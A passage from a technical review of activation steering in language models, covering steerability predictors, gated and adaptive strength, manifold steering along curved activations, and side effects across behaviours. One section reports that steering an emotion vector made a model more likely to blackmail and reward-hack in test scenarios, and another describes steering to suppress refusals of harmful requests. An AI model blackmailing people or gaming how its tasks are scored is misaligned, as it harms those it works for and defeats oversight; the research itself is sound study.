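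Vector length could explain part of the relation with effect size. When the differences agree, their average is a longer vector, and Braun and colleagues added it without rescaling, so these datasets received a larger push at the same strength. Length would not readily explain why fewer questions moved the wrong way, so the result on reversals is more informative.

A shortage of examples probably isn't the main cause either. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that for most datasets a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. It concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. That is plausible, but separation could also be poor because a dataset mixes several behaviours under one name.

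Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. The correlation was 0.76, and 0.74 after they removed average differences between datasets.

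They also built artificial activations with a known direction for the behaviour. In these, the ratio was high mainly when averaging had recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), and it was only weakly related to how many other features were active. Accidental features of the examples would therefore do harm by pulling the vector away from the true direction.

These predictors apply to whole datasets, so an operator cannot use them to identify which prompt will respond in reverse. They also come from multiple-choice scores. In Bas and Novak's experiments, where a judge scored written answers, the separation between examples was almost uncorrelated with success. Evidently, a vector that shifts the choice between two given answers can be less effective at producing fluent text that shows the trait.

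The effect of steering may also depend on how well a concept's direction lines up with the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures this alignment between the concept's representation and the output scores, and calls it linear accessibility. Across 24 families of binary concepts, steering was stronger where accessibility was higher. Some concepts were present in the activations but poorly aligned with the output, and steering had no effect on them until late layers.

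### Variation across models and concepts

Tan and colleagues found that steering tended to work well on the same datasets in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. But the rank correlation would be just as high if one model responded much more weakly than the other on every dataset.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models, from 14 families and with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences between them. They used function vectors and task vectors rather than the contrastive vectors of the earlier studies. Both types are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, for tasks such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researcher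 adds it to the activation on a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, which replaces the activation on the new prompt.

The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the accuracy the model reaches with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% recovered | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
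|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

All three rows use the best layer, and for the second row Da Silva and colleagues also searched over the number of heads and eight strengths from 0.5 to 64. Choosing the best of so many results favours the method, yet about a quarter of the combinations still recovered less than half of the accuracy. The best strengths and layers differed between models, and the researchers found no property of the models' design that explained the differences.

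*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of steered outputs, with about 1.4 million responses. They cover every combination of 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three small models and two kinds of steering vector, one applied at 45 strengths and the other at 18. A judge model labelled each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered (no longer a coherent answer to the prompt).

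For some concepts, responses went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths. For others, the change was gradual, which left a wider range of useful settings. Responses also varied between prompts, as they had with the Eiffel Tower feature, but less than between concepts. This weakens the case that every prompt needs its own setting, at least for general instructions like those Fan and colleagues used. Choosing one strength for each concept may capture much of the benefit.

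### Differences in the starting activation

The log-odds formula implies that the same vector can change the outcome on one prompt but not on another, because the two prompts start with different log-odds.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models towards "unknown" on 4,000 questions about little-known facts. This made them abstain far more often on questions they had been getting wrong with low confidence than on those they had been getting wrong with high confidence. A fixed strength therefore leaves many confident errors in place, and these are the errors a developer would most like to prevent.

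One response is to make the change proportional to the existing activation values. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected numbers in the activation by a factor instead of adding a constant to them. With a factor of 1.5, a value of 4 becomes 6 and a value of 0.2 becomes 0.3. *IDEEA* (2026) argues that both the direction and the strength of the vector should depend on the input.

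### Setting the strength for each input

If an operator knew where a prompt started and how fast it responded, the right strength would follow from simple arithmetic. To move the log-odds from ℓ to a target t at a rate of a per unit of strength takes

α = (t − ℓ) / a

If the target is 1 and the rate is 2, a prompt with ℓ = −5 needs a strength of 3, a prompt with ℓ = −1 needs a strength of 1, and a prompt already at ℓ = 1 needs none. Most adaptive methods estimate something like ℓ by measuring how far the activation is from the desired behaviour.

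MERA, which Hedström and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a linear classifier that separates unwanted from wanted examples. It pushes the activation in proportion to its distance from the classifier's boundary, with a margin chosen on separate data. In this respect it resembles the reflection method that Herbster and colleagues tested on honesty and compassion.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead put a gate on any existing method. They trained a small classifier at each layer on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. For every token, it estimates the probability g(h) that the activation h comes from toxic text, and the steered activation becomes

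h′ = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

where T(h) is what the original method would have produced. If T adds αv, the formula reduces to h + g(h)αv. At α = 10, a token with a gate value of 0.9 receives a push of 9, and one with a value of 0.02 receives 0.2.

They tested the gate on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. For each method, they chose the overall strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by at most 5 per cent and lowering MMLU scores by at most 3 per cent. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores in per cent.

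| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Classifier direction, fixed strength | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| Classifier direction with gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| Difference of averages, fixed strength | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of averages with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

On the classifier direction, the gate removed a further 4 to 5 percentage points of toxicity with about the same loss of general ability. MERA also improved on a fixed strength, by 2 to 3.5 points. The gate's developers ran the comparison, so independent tests might find a smaller gap between the gate and MERA. The gain comes largely from avoiding damage on harmless text, which allows a stronger push on toxic text within the same overall limit on damage.

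The benefit of gating varies between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a similar gate raised the gain in abstentions on uncertain errors from 12 to 25 percentage points in Qwen, but only from 25 to 29 in Llama and from 15 to 17 in Gemma. These comparisons matched the gated and ungated versions by their unwanted effect on another group of questions.

Neither method handles prompts that respond in reverse. A gate value lies between 0 and 1, so it can weaken the push but cannot reverse it. The rate a in the formula for α is negative for these prompts, and a method that assumes a positive rate pushes hardest on the prompts that start furthest from the target.

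Predicting how steering will affect a prompt requires measuring its effect on that prompt. Fan and colleagues let the steered model write a few tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model and compared the activations across several layers. They used a classifier to predict from these differences whether the full response would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. For steering vectors made from a difference of averages, the classifier's macro-F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.80 on concepts from its training set and 0.72 on new ones. By using these predictions to choose the steering strength, they came close to the best achievable success rate without generating and judging a full response at every setting.

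## What happens when a concept follows a curve and not a straight line?

A straight path between two activations gives sensible outputs along the way only if the activations for intermediate values lie near it. For some concepts they don't, so a steering vector can lead through the wrong part of activation space even when its strength is chosen separately for each prompt. When a language model works out a day of the week, for example, its activations for the seven answers lie roughly on a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. This circle is a simple activation manifold, the curved surface on which a model's natural activations for a set of related concepts lie.

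### The shortcut across the circle

Suppose the seven days of the week sit evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are about 51 degrees apart. If the angle between two days is θ, the midpoint of the straight line between them lies cos(θ/2) from the centre.

| Days apart | Angle θ | Distance along the circle | Straight-line distance | Radius of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
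| 2 | 103° | 1.80 | 1.56 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 154° | 2.69 | 1.95 | 0.22 |

A straight line between neighbouring days stays close to the circle. The midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday, however, lies only 0.22 radii from the centre, far from any activation the model computes when it answers such questions.

An activation can leave the circle without making the output jump. Suppose later layers score each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's position. On the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, Wednesday has the highest score from 36 per cent of the way along, Thursday from 50 per cent and Friday from 64 per cent. The days still come in order, but at the midpoint Wednesday's score exceeds Tuesday's by less than a quarter of the margin it would have on the circle.

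The result changes if each day also has a direction of its own, at right angles to the circle. The midpoint of the straight path then contains half of Tuesday's own component and half of Friday's, but none of Wednesday's or Thursday's. If these components are longer than about 0.55 times the circle's radius, Wednesday and Thursday never score highest, and the answer changes directly from Tuesday to Friday. An experimenter who tried only the straight path would conclude that the variable is a switch.

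### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. For the days of the week, they used 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. Their method, manifold steering, has four steps:

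1. Reduce each activation to its position along the 64 directions in which the activations vary most.
2. Average the activations for all questions with the same correct answer. Seven of the questions have the answer Wednesday, for example.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, that passes exactly through the seven averages and closes on itself. Each point on it has a coordinate u, which for the days is the angle around the loop.
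4. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, move u evenly from Tuesday's value to Friday's. At each of 50 points, replace the model's activation with the corresponding point on the curve.

If s is the function that turns a coordinate into a point on the curve, the two kinds of path are

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. Both methods replace the activation instead of adding to it, so they resemble clamping more than ordinary steering.

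The researchers averaged the output probabilities over 16 questions. On the curved path, probability moved from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. On straight paths, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The same contrast appeared for months, letters and ages. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the task was higher than that of any single answer.

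Some of this order is built in, because the curve passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, and inserting those averages should produce those answers. The outputs from points between the averages are more informative. A path of short straight segments, from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday to Friday, would be a useful comparison, since segments between neighbours stay close to the circle.

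Part of the difference in the outputs may come from how much of the activation each method replaced. Manifold steering changed only the 64 chosen components, while linear steering replaced the whole activation and so also removed other information about the prompt.

### Distances between activations and between outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. They averaged the distributions for each correct answer and took the square root of every probability. Ordinary distance between these square roots then gives the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

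d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The outputs also form a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on the correct day and much of the rest on its neighbours. If it gives 80 per cent to the correct day and 10 per cent to each neighbour, the output for Friday is at a distance of 0.66 from the output for Saturday, 0.95 from the one for Sunday and 1 from the one for Monday. The largest possible distance is 1, so the direct distance soon stops growing, while the distance along the curve keeps increasing.

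The researchers then tested whether distances along the activation curve match distances along the output curve. They also measured how unnatural the steered outputs were. For each output p, they found the nearest point q on the output curve and calculated

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is zero when p matches a natural output. They call the sum over the 50 points of a path its energy.

| Task | Possible answers | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, straight line | Energy, curve | Energy, straight line |
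|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Distances along the activation curve match the output distances much better than straight-line distances do in every task. The curve for days also seems to bend through more than two dimensions, because on a perfect circle, straight-line distances would have a correlation of about 0.98 with distances along the circle, higher than the 0.89 in the table. This fits the toy example in which each day has its own direction.

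Energy was 2.6 to 3.0 times lower along the curve, but it measures only whether outputs look natural, not whether they come in order. A path that stayed at Tuesday and then jumped to Friday from one point to the next would have an energy close to zero, because both answers are natural. For days of the week, linear steering had an energy of 0.93, or only about 0.02 per point, so most outputs on the straight paths must have been close to natural ones. The evidence for jumps comes from the plots of probability along each path.

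The low correlation for ages also does not rule out graded control along a straight line. Heinzerling and Inui made the birth years given by another model progressively earlier or later by moving along single directions.

### Working back from the output

The curve might fit the activations well without being the path needed to produce the outputs. To test this, Wurgaft and colleagues reversed the experiment. They chose 20 target distributions along the output curve, such as those between Thursday and Sunday, and used an optimisation algorithm to search for activations that produce them. The search started on the straight line and did not use the fitted activation curve.

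The paths it found lay closer to the curve than straight lines did, as measured by an R² score, which is 1 for a path that lies exactly on the curve. For days, months and letters, the paths it found scored 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For age, the scores were 0.47 for the path it found and 0.24 for the straight line.

The result for days is the cleanest because the search in the other three tasks included a small penalty for activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints. A straight line across a loop passes through shorter activations, so this penalty may have pushed the path outwards, towards the curve. The R² score also does not measure deviation outside the few directions in which the curve extends. The experiment is good evidence that natural outputs require a bent path, but it does not show that only one such path exists.

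### Grids, uncertainty and a video model

The method also works with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a 2,048-word random walk over the grid. The model learned which words were neighbours from this prompt alone, since the layout was arbitrary and could not have been learned from its training text. Its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the predicted position vertically with little horizontal change, and moving along the other did the reverse. Straight paths again produced jumps.

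Llama 3.1 70B was less certain of the answer when it had to add more days to a weekday (such as 16 to 20 days after Monday). Its activations formed a stack of circles, ordered by the number of days added. Moving around any of the three circles tested kept the days in order, but the output distributions were more spread out on the circles for larger additions. Position around a circle could therefore control the answer, while position in the stack could separately control the model's confidence in it.

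The last test used a small network trained to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley. Moving the network's activation along a fitted curve made the car travel smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames. Moving it along the straight line between the same two positions produced frames in which the car was blurred or its position was unclear, and then the car jumped to its destination.

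Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.99 in this model, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks because some agreement was built in. The researchers calculated the "outputs", which were probabilities over positions, from the activation's distance to the average activation at each position. The predicted frames are a more independent test. The straight-line correlation is so low because the curve nearly closes on itself, which puts the wall on the left and the goal on the right close together in activation space.

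### Shifting an inferred average

With days of the week, a straight path can skip the intermediate answers. When the output is a whole distribution, a straight path can reach the right mean but also change the spread. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match the distribution the list was drawn from. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so a single next-token distribution shows both the mean and the spread the model has inferred.

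One experiment used ordinary difference-of-averages steering to move last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300 halfway towards those from lists with a mean of 700. Both kinds of list had a standard deviation of 100, so the intended result was a distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. The mean moved as intended, but the distribution became much wider. Moving the activations along a spline fitted through the average activations for lists with means from 300 to 700 largely kept the original spread.

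A straight line looks as if it should work at the last layer. The token scores are a linear function of the normalised vector, so the halfway vector gives roughly the average of the two sets of scores. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number x is

constant − (x − μ)² / 2σ²

The average of two such curves, centred on 300 and 700, is a curve of the same width centred on 500. The widening therefore suggests that the model's probabilities for distant numbers fall less steeply than this formula requires. With a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, the number 700 should be about 3,000 times less likely than 300. If the model gave every number at least about 1/150 of the probability of the most likely one, the halfway distribution would have a standard deviation of more than 200.

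The model also passes through wide distributions when nobody steers it. Sarfati and colleagues gave it lists that switched from a mean of 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of its predictions moved quickly, but the spread grew and then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Wide distributions therefore occur naturally in this model, and they lie off the curve only because the researchers fitted the curve to lists with a standard deviation of 100. That is the right choice for an operator who wants to change only the mean.

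At the last layer, linear classifiers could identify with 99 per cent accuracy which of nine means a list had, so here too a value that is easy to read can be hard to set cleanly. The researchers also steered with a direction that changed smoothly from one classifier to the next, but this preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500.

Sarfati and colleagues tried to set the mean and the spread together by adding a shift along the curve for each, but the result missed the activations that the model computes for those combinations. To set both, an operator would need to map the surface that these activations form, using lists that combine different means with different spreads.

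### Which concepts have a curve to follow

These concepts all have a known structure and a limited set of values. The researchers could therefore write questions for every value, average the activations for each, and decide which averages the curve should join. They could also check the result from a single token, because the model's answer was a value of the concept. Nobody has a comparable list of intermediate values for sycophancy or refusal. Wurgaft and colleagues name both as concepts still to be tested, and they leave control over longer replies to future work.

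The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. The experiments used layer 28 so that the model would have finished computing the concept. Changing an activation this late is close to choosing the answer directly, and the experiments do not establish whether the same curves would work for a quantity the model still has to use in its reasoning.

A straight line is still adequate for many purposes. Both paths end at Friday, so the curve offers little to an operator who wants Friday and doesn't need the days in between. Small moves along a straight line, such as from one day to the next, stay near the curve anyway. A yes-or-no choice has no intermediate answers to skip, which may be one reason the log-odds formula fitted the persona experiments well over moderate strengths.

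### Learned steering without a fitted curve

For open-ended behaviour, one alternative is to train an intervention whose effect depends on the text. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, train small changes to the matrices that each attention block uses to compare tokens and pass information between them:

W′ = W + λABᵀ

A and B are narrow matrices, so the change has far fewer parameters than W. Training uses pairs of answers to the same instruction and makes the answer that shows a described concept more likely relative to the other. The same trained changes can be used for every concept, including new ones, because the input includes a description of the concept.

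The effect varies with the text even though A and B stay fixed. Ignoring word position, the change in how strongly token i attends to token j is proportional to

zᵢMzⱼᵀ

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two tokens' normalised activations and M is a fixed matrix that depends on the original weights and the trained changes. Unlike with a steering vector, the same token therefore receives a different push depending on the words around it.

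The table compares MetaSteer with prompting on *AxBench*, which is scored out of 2. It also compares MetaSteer with the best earlier method on a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, which is scored out of 100.

| Model | AxBench: prompting | AxBench: MetaSteer | Language: earlier method | Language: MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
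| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 80.4 | 81.6 |

MetaSteer scored higher in every row, and the six models lost at most about half a percentage point on MMLU. The methods were about equal on a test of personality traits, where nearly every score was already close to the maximum. The *AxBench* scores here are not comparable with those for SAE features, because they match the harmonic mean of the three average scores, whereas the original measure takes the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging.

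The comparison with prompting gives MetaSteer an advantage because its training examples come from the group that built *AxBench*, although the test concepts were new. MetaSteer also reads a description of the concept, so part of the gain may come from training the model to follow descriptions better. The results are evidence that a trained, context-dependent intervention can work well, but they do not show that curved activations are the reason.

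They also provide no evidence of graded control, because Jafari and colleagues kept the strength λ fixed at 1.

In a separate analysis, Jafari and colleagues examined where a straight direction is a good approximation. For 150 concepts, they compared the average change MetaSteer makes to the activations with an ordinary steering vector for the same concept. The two matched best for changes that affect a whole response, such as answering in Korean or writing in a particular format. They matched less well for argument framing and the development of a discourse, which the researchers attribute to these concepts' dependence on context.

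However, the groups are loose. The one labelled "argumentative framing" also includes writing exactly two sentences and including a web link, which concern format. Averaging can also hide dependence on context. If MetaSteer moves one prompt's activation by (1, 1) and another's by (1, −1), the average change is (1, 0). A steering vector along (1, 0) would align perfectly with this average but be 45 degrees away from the change on each prompt.

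The researchers acknowledge that low agreement is just as ambiguous, because a different straight direction might still work. They used the same 150 concepts that Fan and colleagues steered at many strengths, so comparing the two sets of results could test whether concepts with low agreement also have a narrower range of useful strengths.

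## Why does changing one variable alter other behaviours?

Variables are entangled when an intervention aimed at one also changes what another controls. For example, changing Claude's "pro-life stance" feature also changed the model's answers about immigration. A response curve records only one output, so it can look smooth even when the same settings change other, unmeasured behaviours.

Changing one variable can alter another behaviour because their directions overlap, so moving an activation along one also moves it along the other. It can also happen because later layers use a single direction for several purposes. Or the behaviours may go together in the world, as insults and a negative tone do, so a model that produces one will tend to produce the other. A remedy for one of these causes may not fix the other two.

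### Overlapping directions

Suppose u and v are directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a researcher steers along u with a strength of 5. The activation's position along v then changes by

v·(h + 5u) − v·h = 5(v·u) = 5 × 0.6 = 3

The researcher can prevent this by first subtracting the part of u that lies along v:

u′ = u − (u·v)v

In two dimensions, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), this gives u′ = (0.64, −0.48). Its dot product with v is 0, so steering along u′ leaves the position along v unchanged. Its length is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, down from 1. To move the activation by 5 along u, as before, the researcher must now add a vector of length 5/0.8 = 6.25. The table gives the corresponding figures for other cosines.

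| Cosine of u and v | Movement along v from a push of 5 along u | Length of u′ | Push needed without the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 5.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 11.5 |

The correction adds little to the push when the two directions have a cosine of 0.3, but at 0.9 it more than doubles the push, and large pushes damage the text. A cosine of 0.6 is very unlikely to arise by chance. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so a push of 5 along one would move the activation by only about 0.08 along the other.

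Subtracting the overlap guarantees only that the position along v stays the same at the steered layer. Later layers may still use u′ to compute the other behaviour. The correction also assumes that v is the direction those layers use, which may be false even if v predicts the behaviour well.

Emotion variables may overlap, so changing one can also change others. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short synthetic stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, so that small changes could be measured. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its anger ratings and lowered its happiness ratings.

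The researchers could partly predict these side effects from a low-dimensional map of the model's ratings, on which they placed each emotion at the centre of the passages that scored highest for it. Steering towards one emotion tended to raise another more when the two were closer on this map, with a correlation of 0.65. For six literary genres, the correlation was 0.42. Both correlations may overstate how well the map predicts side effects. The significance level reported for genres fits a calculation with 36 pairs better than one with 30, which suggests that it included each genre's effect on itself. Such effects are naturally large and have a distance of zero, so including them would strengthen the correlation.

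The map doesn't establish that overlapping directions cause the side effects, because real associations between emotions predict the same result. It comes from ratings of ordinary stories, in which sad events often accompany angry ones. The model's activations and human judgements also have a similar structure to the ratings. Distances between emotions on the map of ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with distances on a similar map of the activations, and 0.93 with distances between the same emotions in a study of human judgements.

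Steering towards six arbitrary concepts had weaker intended effects and stronger side effects than steering towards emotions or genres. Because the six concepts are unrelated, real associations cannot easily explain the side effects among them. The steering vectors may have been imprecise, or steering may have changed how the model used the rating scale in general.

Side effects also depended on how the researchers found the vector. Vectors made from a difference of averages had weaker side effects than linear probe directions, but their largest effect on the intended concept was also smaller. A fair comparison would need strengths at which both kinds of vector change the intended concept equally. The researchers also had to apply the probe directions at seven layers at once, because later layers undid a change made at only one.

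### One direction with several uses

Suppose moving one unit along some direction adds 2 to the log-odds that a model refuses a request and subtracts 1 from the log-odds that it flatters the user. Because the same direction produces both effects, removing it to prevent the change in flattery would also remove the control over refusals. To change refusals alone, an operator would have to offset the change in flattery with another variable that affects only flattery, or intervene in a later part of the network, where the two effects have separated.

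Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe possible examples in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token. They subtracted the average over all the emotions from each emotion's average, and removed the directions that accounted for half the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors represent emotion concepts, and the researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

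Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. It also made reward hacking more likely, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it properly. These are different acts, so later layers seem to use the vector in more than one way. This is probably because desperate characters in stories often break several kinds of rules. An association in the training text can thus become a shared variable inside the model.

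Weakening the "calm" vector had the same effects as strengthening the "desperate" vector, and the two controls are probably not independent. The calm vector directly lowers the score of the token "desperate", which suggests that the two vectors point in partly opposite directions. If their cosine were −0.6, pushing the activation 5 units towards calm would also move it 3 units away from desperation.

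Emotion vectors also influenced which tasks the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which included formatting data into tables and helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They then steered with emotion vectors at several middle layers, on the words describing half of the activities. The steering strength was half the typical length of an activation.

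The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77 per cent of comparisons after the rise and about 15 per cent after the fall. Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's natural activation had predicted the model's preferences. The experiment used only one steering strength, so it cannot show whether preferences change gradually as strength increases.

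A stronger vector can change which action a model takes as well as how often it acts. Suppose a model in a test could either threaten to publish a secret or actually publish it. At a moderate strength of an anger vector, it makes a threat in 40 runs out of 100 and publishes the secret in 5. At a higher strength, it makes a threat in 10 and publishes in 80. The stronger setting would look safer on a curve of threats alone, although the total number of harmful actions has risen from 45 to 90. To notice this, an experimenter has to count every kind of action at each strength.

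An operator who turns down anger to get a gentler tone might also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. In transcripts from Claude's training, the "angry" vector was active when the model refused such requests, including one for features meant to make children addicted. This activity alone does not show that refusals depend on the vector. Testing that would require intervening on it.

### Behaviours that go together in text

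Some side effects would occur no matter how an operator produced the behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, looked for side effects in summaries written by 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They made steering vectors for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic, usually building each vector from 100 contrasting pairs of texts. They added these vectors at strengths from −5 to 5 while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers, usually with 250 texts for each setting.

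At moderate strengths, steering one property usually did not change the others. The exception was that steering Qwen3 32B towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, although steering it towards negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. The researchers point out that toxic text is usually negative, but a negative summary need not insult anyone.

Overlap alone would not produce this one-sided result, because the cosine of two directions is the same whichever one the researcher steers along. The shape of the response curve could also produce it. Suppose a summary starts with log-odds of −8 for toxicity, and steering towards negative sentiment adds 2. The probability of toxicity rises from 0.03 to 0.25 per cent, which would be hard to detect in 250 summaries. Even the toxicity vector hardly changed the toxicity of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries at strengths below 2. Steering towards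 negative sentiment may therefore have changed the position along the toxicity direction without any visible effect.

Prompting Llama 3.1 8B to write toxic summaries also lowered their sentiment scores, so the side effect doesn't depend on adding a vector. Part of the effect probably comes from the measurement, since one of the two sentiment measures uses a list of positive and negative words, and an insult lowers its score by itself.

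Tone can also conflict with accuracy, because a cheerful summary of bad news has to omit or invent facts. One news article described criticism of the airline Finnair over its statements about flights in Ukrainian airspace. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B reported the criticism. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring passengers. Plain language can report the same facts as technical language, and steering for readability led to fewer inventions.

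The next table shows the intended effect and two side effects of readability steering. GPT-5 mini scored each property from 0 to 1. Higher steering strengths push towards simpler language.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
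| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Between strengths of −1 and 0.5, simplicity changes gradually over most of its range, while faithfulness and fluency barely change. Above 0.5, the text gets no simpler, and above 1, faithfulness and fluency decline quickly. The side effects therefore have their own response curves, and measuring them at only one strength would be misleading, since they would seem negligible at 1 and severe at 2.

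### Side effects across safety tests

Safety behaviours are a harder case because developers care about many of them at once. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used the *SteeringSafety* benchmark, first released in 2025 as *SteeringControl*, to compare five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The interventions had five aims: to stop the models refusing harmful requests, to reduce two kinds of hallucination, and to reduce two kinds of bias. After each intervention, the researchers also measured the other behaviours, using 18 datasets in all.

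They summarise the side effects in one number:

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − unsteered score)² )

The average covers the datasets outside the steered category. Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight. If three scores stay the same and a fourth falls by 20 percentage points, the entanglement is 10 points, the same as if all four had changed by 10. An improvement raises the measure as much as an equal loss, and chance variation can only increase it. A developer therefore needs the individual changes as well as the summary.

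Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging a conversation unnecessarily, were affected most, with losses of up to 76 per cent. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on a test of everyday moral judgement by up to 26 per cent, with a severe loss in Llama and a negligible one in Qwen. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25 per cent to the right or 28 per cent to the left. Scores on reasoning tests hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2 per cent.

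Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma's political opinions to the left and Llama's to the right. If accuracy and political opinion went together in the training text, reducing hallucination should move opinions the same way in most models. The opposite shifts are therefore evidence against a real association. They more likely come from how each model arranges its directions, or from what else each vector happened to contain.

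Two methods with the same aim can also have opposite side effects. Siu and colleagues steered Llama against unsupported factual claims in two ways. A vector along the main direction of variation in the contrasting examples also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, but a difference-of-averages vector from multiple-choice answers increased them. This suggests that no single direction controls both kinds of hallucination, though the comparison is imperfect because the researchers added one vector at every token and the other only at tokens after the instruction.

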